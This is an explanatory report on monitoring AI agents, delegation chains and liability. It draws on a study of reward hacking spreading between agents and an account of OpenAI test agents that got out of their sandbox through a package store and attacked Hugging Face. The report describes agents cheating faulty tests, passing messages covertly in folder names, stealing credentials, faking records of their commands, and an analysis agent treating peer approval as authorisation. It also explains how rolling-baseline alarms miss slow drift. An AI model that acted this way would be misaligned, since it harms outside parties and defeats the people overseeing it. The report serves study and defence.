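An agent that behaves well when tested alone may behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one automatic test wrongly rejected correct code. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed the test, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

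Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Honest warnings worked better if they came early. When one agent cheated and nobody warned the others, 61 of 80 followed. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

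Vaid also tested whether the habit lasted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, so the handover removed most of the effect.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these staged experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in a real company. They do suggest that testing an agent on its own can give a misleading result, and that deleting a bad example from a shared record may be safer than marking it as rejected, though the company should keep a separate copy for investigators.

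### Five measures of drift

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft profile proposes five measures that a company can track while an agent works. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

- **Action rate:** how many tool calls the agent makes in an hour.
- **Permission requests:** how often it asks for access that it does not have.
- **Calls across boundaries:** how often it contacts systems outside the accounts department.
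- **Delegation depth:** how many agents there are between the finance manager's instruction and the final action.
- **Error rate:** how often its tool calls or tasks fail.

All five measures are easy to collect because they come from logs, and none requires anyone to know the right answer to a task. They would probably reveal when an agent had started browsing unfamiliar websites or creating chains of helpers. In Measure 2.4, NIST calls for monitoring in production but does not specify measures like these.

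The five measures would be much less useful for detecting the failures in the experiments. Cheating that passes an automatic test makes the error rate look better. An agent that leaves work undone without reporting it may make fewer tool calls, but so may an agent that has less work to do. The invoice agent could also start paying duplicates without changing any of the measures much. A company would need to add at least one measure of the work itself, such as the share of invoices that the agent refers to a clerk, and have someone check a random sample of finished tasks.

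The Alliance also sets out steps for correcting a change in behaviour once it is detected. At the imaginary company, someone who received an alarm might first restrict the agent to small payments, then compare its recent actions with the approved baseline and look for the cause. Depending on what they found, they might return to the previous model version, clear the agent's memory or remove a tool. They would then repeat the tests before restoring the agent's full powers. If the change turned out to be harmless, they could approve a new baseline and record why.

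OpenAI followed a similar process with its long-running model. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that examines the whole series of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

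### When the alarm should go off

Suppose the invoice agent runs 24 hours a day and makes an average of 40 tool calls an hour. If the calls are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly count is √40, or about 6.3. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average will go off at about 59 calls in an hour.

If use grows by 2% a week, the average after *n* weeks is 40 × 1.02ⁿ, which reaches 59 after about 20 weeks. Some busy hours will set off the alarm earlier. By week 10, when the average is 49, roughly one hour in 15 will do so.

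If the company instead compares each hour with the average of the previous four weeks, so that the alarm adjusts to ordinary growth, the agent's gradual increase in calls never triggers the alarm. The baseline rises with the agent's activity, so the current rate is always only about 5% above it, while the alarm requires a jump of 47% at the start of the year and 29% at the end. By the end of the year, the agent is making about 112 calls an hour, nearly three times as many as when the company approved it.

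A rolling baseline is still useful for detecting sudden jumps. To detect slow growth, the company also needs a fixed baseline that it changes only after reviewing the agent. It should probably count calls per invoice as well, because 112 calls an hour may just mean it has more suppliers.

False alarms become a problem when there are many agents. A company with 1,000 agents that checks each one hourly makes 24,000 checks a day. Under the normal approximation, each check has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, which gives about 32 false alarms a day. The real number would be somewhat higher, because very busy hours are more common than the normal curve suggests, and higher still if work arrives in bursts.

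Daily totals are better for detecting slow growth. The average total is 960 calls, with a standard deviation of √960, or about 31, so the alarm goes off at about 1,053. Growth of 2% a week reaches that level in the fifth week rather than the twentieth, and 1,000 agents produce only one or two false alarms a day. But a daily total can hide a short attack. If an attacker caused the agent to make 100 calls in one hour, the day's total would rise to only about 1,020. To catch such attacks, the company could keep an hourly alarm but raise its threshold to about 72 calls.

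More complicated measures also need carefully set thresholds. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose comparing an agent's written reasoning with at least 500 approved examples. They tested the idea on 17 simulated agents for financial work. One common way of setting the threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest risk tier because of differences in sample size. When they corrected for this, the monitor flagged every drifting agent and no normal ones. The result is encouraging, but the data was simulated, and a monitor that relies on written reasoning could miss a fault like Astra's, which often left no clear trace in its reasoning.

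### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, collects practitioners' views on monitoring. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. Workshop participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

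Drift comes under functionality. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Detecting this is hard partly because a company often does not know the right answer when the agent acts. Participants also said that organisations need to set a baseline and then decide how large a deviation should trigger a review.

The report lists fragmented logs as an operational barrier. Records of the invoice agent's actions might be split among the model's supplier, the bank and the company's own mail system. When several agents work at once, delays between systems make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant, so an investigator could struggle to establish which agent acted first.

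The report lists deceptive behaviour under security. It warns that a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring, so the problem can also arise after deployment. This is another reason to keep logs where the agent cannot access them.

The report describes what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how often agents drift. According to NIST's announcement of 9 March 2026, *New Report*, the basic questions it leaves open include how often organisations should monitor and whether that should depend on the level of risk. The AI RMF recommends monitoring, but by NIST's own account there are few trusted standards for how to do it.

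### What testing can promise and what field data could settle

A company can test an agent before deployment to estimate how often one version fails with particular tools on work similar to the test. Testing can also help the company choose between two versions, as it did at Nubank. But the failure rate may change after the supplier updates the model, the agent's memory fills up or other agents become involved. An approval should therefore specify the model version, tools and kind of work it covers, and should lapse when any of them changes.

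A field study could measure how much agents drift and why. Researchers could follow several hundred agents at different companies for a year, recording their failures on live work and every change to their models, tools and memory. Each week, they would run every agent on the same set of past tasks in a copy of its real working environment. If an agent's results changed on both the past tasks and live work, the likely cause would be the agent, whereas a change only on live work would more likely come from the work or its surroundings. Clearing the memory of a randomly chosen half of the agents each month would show how much memory contributes to drift.

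The study would have to be large to detect changes in rare failures. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 invoices from before the change and 2,300 from after it. One company that handles 1,000 invoices a month could collect those in about five months. For a rise from one failure in 10,000 to two, researchers would need about 235,000 invoices from each period, which would take the same company nearly 40 years to collect. Companies would have to pool their records to learn whether the most expensive failures are becoming more common, but participants in NIST's workshops said that companies currently have little incentive to report incidents.

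## Can responsibility be traced through a chain of agents?

When an agent sends money to the wrong place, somebody has to work out what happened and who should bear the loss. This is hard even with one agent. If several agents shared the work, each acting on the previous one's message, a company may have a complete record of events and still not know whom to hold responsible.

People use "accountability" for three separate questions, which is part of the trouble. The questions are what happened (traceability), who allowed it (authorisation) and who must answer for the result (responsibility). The table applies these questions to the case in which the invoice agent's helper reads a fraudster's web page and the invoice agent then pays.

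| Question | What settles it | Answer in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability: what happened? | Logs that the agents cannot alter | The helper reported false bank details as confirmed, and the invoice agent paid |
| Authorisation: who allowed it? | A record of the permissions and instructions in force that day | The manager said to clear the backlog, which may or may not have covered creating a helper |
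| Responsibility: who must answer for it? | Law, contracts and company policy | The company, the software's supplier or the bank, or some combination |

Suppose the company's log contains every message, web page and payment in order. That is enough to answer only the first question. The log includes the manager's instruction, but whether that instruction allowed a helper depends on what the company had permitted at the time, and somebody may have changed the settings since. Even a full history of permissions would not determine who bears the loss.

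### How authority can grow along a chain

Suppose the finance manager is allowed to approve payments of up to $10,000, and the company has cut the invoice agent's limit to $2,000. The agent creates a helper, which logs in to the bank through an old account that allows payments of up to $50,000.

Nobody should be able to pass on more authority than they have. The helper's limit should therefore be the smallest in the chain:

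min($10,000, $2,000, $50,000) = $2,000

But the bank checks only the account that makes the request. If the helper pays with its own account, the real limit is $50,000, which is 25 times what the company allowed the invoice agent and five times what the manager could approve in person.

This is another example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permission to carry out a request from someone who lacks that permission. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, had permission to write in a directory that also held the computer's billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to put its debugging output in the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

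If the bank refuses the invoice agent's request to pay a $6,000 bill, the agent may have its helper try instead, even if no attacker is involved.

One remedy is a credential that each holder can narrow but never widen. Google researchers published a design of this kind in 2014 and called the credentials macaroons. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The bank issues the company a credential with a tag, *t*₀, which it computes with a secret key.
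2. The company adds the restriction *r*₁, "no payment above $2,000", and computes a new tag, *t*₁ = *H*(*t*₀, *r*₁). It gives the agent the restriction and *t*₁, but keeps *t*₀ to itself.
3. The agent adds *r*₂, "this supplier only, today only", computes *t*₂ = *H*(*t*₁, *r*₂), and gives the helper the restrictions and *t*₂.
4. When the helper asks for a payment, the bank recomputes the tags from its secret key and checks that the payment satisfies both restrictions.

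Here *H* is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. To remove *r*₂, the helper would need *t*₁, which it cannot work out from *t*₂. It could add a third restriction, but it could not get back to $2,000 for any supplier, let alone $50,000.

The company would still have to close the old $50,000 account, or the helper could ignore the narrow credential and use the old account instead. Ten helpers could also spend $20,000 between them unless the bank kept a running total for the whole chain. Anyone who copies a simple credential of this type can use it unless the bank requires proof of who is presenting it.

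### Proposals for authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a system based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards commonly used for logins. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records which permissions the user gave the agent. A bank could then check all three before making a payment. NIST's identity tenets similarly call for linking an agent to whoever launched it.

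OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (2020) shows why such a link is not enough. The standard lets a token carry a nested list of every party that has handled a request. But a system that receives the token must base its access decision only on the current party and the token's permissions, not on the earlier parties. The list helps an investigator afterwards. A bank that followed the standard could see that a request came through an agent with a $2,000 limit and still pay $50,000, unless the token's issuer had already narrowed its permissions.

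A company can immediately adopt narrowing credentials between its own agents, but all these proposals also depend on the bank, because most of the money leaves through systems the company doesn't run.

### The accountability register

In its draft agentic profile, the Cloud Security Alliance proposes that organisations keep an accountability register, which records the people who answer for an agent's actions. The draft also covers monitoring of whole chains of agents as well as single ones, and oversight boundaries, which are the points past which an agent needs a person's decision.

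The imaginary company's register might contain these entries:

| Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent has | Head of finance systems |
| How much it may pay | Finance manager |
| Whether it may create helpers, and what they may do | Finance manager, with the security team's agreement |
| When to stop it, and when to restart it | Duty manager, with a named deputy at weekends |
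| What to ask the model's supplier after an incident | Purchasing manager |

An oversight boundary might let a helper look up a supplier's bank details but require a clerk to approve any change to them. For chain monitoring, the company could attach one reference number to the manager's instruction and carry it through every helper to the final payment. Software could then raise an alarm if a chain grew longer than the company allowed, or if a later agent had more access than an earlier one. The access check would have caught the $50,000 account before anybody used it.

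A register sets out responsibility inside the company before anything goes wrong, when people are less tempted to blame each other. It cannot bind the bank, the supplier or a court. It can also be unfair. A finance manager who answers for helpers but cannot stop them becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Each entry should therefore record what the person can do, such as withdraw the agent's credentials.

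### Banks and models with a single owner

Banks have kept a similar register for years. Under model risk management, a bank lists each model with its purpose, inputs, outputs, validation status and owner. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that the people who wrote these rules had in mind models that each had one owner and could not call on one another, such as a credit model that only produced a score.

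This arrangement fails for agents even when every entry in the list is correct. If one team owns an agent that checks suppliers and another owns an agent that pays them, a fault in the first can cause a loss through the second, even if both passed their own tests. The traditional rules encourage a bank to know about the dependency but don't specify what happens to the second agent's approval when the first one fails. An agent's purpose can also change when someone edits its instructions, without anyone recording a change to the model.

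Narayanan and Nagaraj propose an inventory in the form of a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that relies on it. When an agent fails validation, software blocks all the agents downstream. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. That result follows from how they built the graph, so it shows only that the procedure works as designed. Banks might not find it practical, because blocking six agents when one fails a test could be expensive.

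The graph also contains only connections that somebody has declared or that software can find in configuration files. Agents that create helpers as they work, or find their own way to exchange messages, would not appear in it.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Even when the connections are known and the log is complete, an investigator still has to find the mistake that mattered among perhaps thousands of messages. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do this. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

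The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later methods improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model suggest a correction to a suspect step and then predict whether the task would have succeeded. It found the right step in 47.5% of the automatically built systems from the same collection and in 29.3% of the hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for a simpler method. These experiments used models from 2025. Today's models would probably do better, but even an error rate near 50% would be far too high for deciding who pays.

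Which agent is held responsible also depends on how a decisive error is defined. In the invoice case, the helper wrongly confirmed the bank details, and the invoice agent then paid without comparing them with the supplier database. Correcting either mistake would have saved the money. Under the researchers' rule, the helper is responsible because it erred first. A manager might reasonably care more about the invoice agent's failure to check the database, since that check would have stopped other frauds as well.

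Sometimes no single agent should be held responsible for a failure. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 types in three groups: poor design or specification, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of finished work. Several of these are faults in how people built the system, so replacing the agent that made the last mistake would not fix them.

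Fewer studies cover the slower and more hidden ways a chain can go wrong. When Chu sorted papers on agent security by topic, only 9 of the 144 classifications concerned slow or hidden attacks on coordination between agents, the wider supply chain or governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count is uncertain, but the gap is large.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The largest real test of these ideas came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit software flaws. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage.

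The agents worked in closed environments, with some safeguards off so the test would show their full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and 93% of the tasks they later discussed with each other were among these 198.

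The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, a store of software packages they could install from. Artifactory could fetch files from outside, and the agents found flaws that let them make it fetch what they asked for. This made it a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. The agents also found that they could leave messages for one another in its folder names.

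On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on this improvised message board. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers expose its own secrets, and then ran commands on the company's machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for users, and downloaded four private code repositories.

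Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

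The agents had built delegation chains that nobody had planned. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Much of the agents' activity on the board was traceable. The investigators took 100 messages at random, looked for the action that wrote each one, and estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the activity. But the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked by making the record show one command while the computer ran another. The fakes they found were all small, obvious trials, but the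 investigators could not rule out more convincing ones that they had missed.

There was so much text that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. This evidence is more recent than the 2025 experiments and supports the same conclusion. AI can make an investigation of this size possible, but people still need to check its conclusions, and here they could check only some of them.

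One of the analysis agents also mistook approval from other agents for authorisation. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent suggested that this might be less worrying than it seemed, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board. The other agents had no authority to approve such a change, no matter how many of them agreed to it.

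Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a post by Wijk and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had set the dates and questions and could redact the text. The investigation did exclude earlier events in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their account of that one week is still much more detailed than outsiders normally get.

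### Who California says must answer

On 16 November, the California Attorney General sued two OpenAI companies in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, leaving room for up to 100 further defendants. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

California is suing under its unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements as well as unfair practices, and under public nuisance law. It wants court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own figure of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. No court has yet ruled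 on any of these claims.

OpenAI had earlier said the attack showed that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The evidence supports this statement about authorisation, but California's claim is about responsibility. A company can be responsible for something it never authorised, so both sides could be right.

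OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that California had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may be true, but it is also easier to call a risk foreseeable when every laboratory recognises it.

California and OpenAI disagree about how the company found out. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files the next day. In both accounts, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until about a week after the last intrusion.

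Alabama also issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states have jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### What a register would have changed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, which its technical report sets out:

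- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting internet access it should not have had.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- **5 July:** Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and later rebuilt it.
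- **7 July:** The cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

People at OpenAI therefore had much of the information by 27 June, two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, but it had not reached anyone with a clear duty to act on it. If a register had named one person to decide whether tests should stop after a breach of containment and whether they could restart, that person would have had to make that decision at least twice.

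The named person might have made the same choice as the on-call staff. The warnings look obvious in hindsight, but in June nobody had seen hundreds of agents attack another company. Still, OpenAI plans remedies that resemble a register, specifying which teams must respond to such incidents and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

A register would not have directly stopped the agents, because it lists the chains that an organisation has approved and these agents made their own. Separate identities would have helped investigators, because OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential. But OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads after the July outage, and the attack still happened.

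Chain monitoring has slightly better support. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is the company's retrospective judgement of its own product. An alert is also useful only if the person who receives it has the power to stop the test, and the register should specify who has that power.

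A court can use the register to see who was supposed to decide and the incident log to see what they knew, so a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer to keep the entries vague.

### Liability in the United States and the European Union

The law roughly distinguishes between the developer that builds a model or agent, the deployer that puts it into use, and the user who gives it instructions. The imaginary company is a deployer, and its finance manager is a user.

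| Party | What it controls | Main routes to liability in the US | Main routes in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards and updates | Negligence, product liability, contract, consumer protection law | AI Act duties, product liability, contract |
| Deployer | Tools, permissions and monitoring | Negligence, contract | AI Act duties for some uses, national law on contract and fault |
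| User | Instructions | Negligence, though an employer usually answers for its staff | National law, with similar rules for employees |

American law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent cannot itself be liable. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows software to form a contract if the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. If the invoice agent orders 500 boxes of paper, the company probably cannot refuse to pay just because no employee placed the order.

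California went further with a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

Plaintiffs are trying several legal theories against developers. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is suing the company and its chief executive for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims. Both cases concern a chatbot, and neither would settle who pays when a company's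 own agent sends money to a fraudster. American product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

In the EU, the AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the agent built on it, and the deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes an invoice-processing agent among its examples. The agent handles personal data, so data protection law applies, but it falls into the Act's high-risk class only if it also does something like judging people's creditworthiness. The Act's strictest duties would therefore not apply to most invoice agents.

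Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

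The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, but only for harm to people, such as injury, damage to their property or loss of their data. A company that loses $50,000 through its invoice agent cannot claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The company would have to rely on its contract and its country's ordinary law.

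### Should the deployer always pay?

A simple rule, strict responsibility, would make the deployer answer for whatever its agent does, even if the deployer was not careless. The deployer chose to use an agent, decided which tools it got and keeps the savings. It can quickly lower a payment limit or buy insurance. Outsiders would also know whom to approach. The paper supplier whose money went to a fraudster deals with the company and may not know which model the company uses. The supplier would not have to prove which of five agents made the decisive error, which would be difficult because the methods for finding it are unreliable.

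The main objection is that deployers cannot see inside their suppliers' systems. The company may not have the records that would explain a bad payment. If the company always covers the loss, the supplier also has less reason to fix the fault.

The Hugging Face case partly supports this objection. OpenAI was both developer and deployer. It had the model, the logs and the staff who ran the tests, yet the outside investigators still used about $400,000 worth of computing to reconstruct roughly one week of events. A company using another developer's model would have to ask that developer for most of this evidence.

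One answer is to make the deployer pay outsiders in full and then let it recover the supplier's share, but contracts often limit how much it can recover. If the invoice agent costs $500 a month and the supplier has limited its liability to one year's fees, the company can recover at most $6,000 of a $50,000 loss caused by a fault in the model. A large bank could negotiate a higher limit, notice of updates and access to logs after an incident, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

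Strict responsibility is therefore easiest to defend for what a deployer controls, such as the old $50,000 account that nobody closed. For faults inside the model, it would be fair only if suppliers had to disclose what they know. The new EU directive has a rule of this type for injured consumers. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. Businesses that buy agents have no equivalent unless they write one into the contract.
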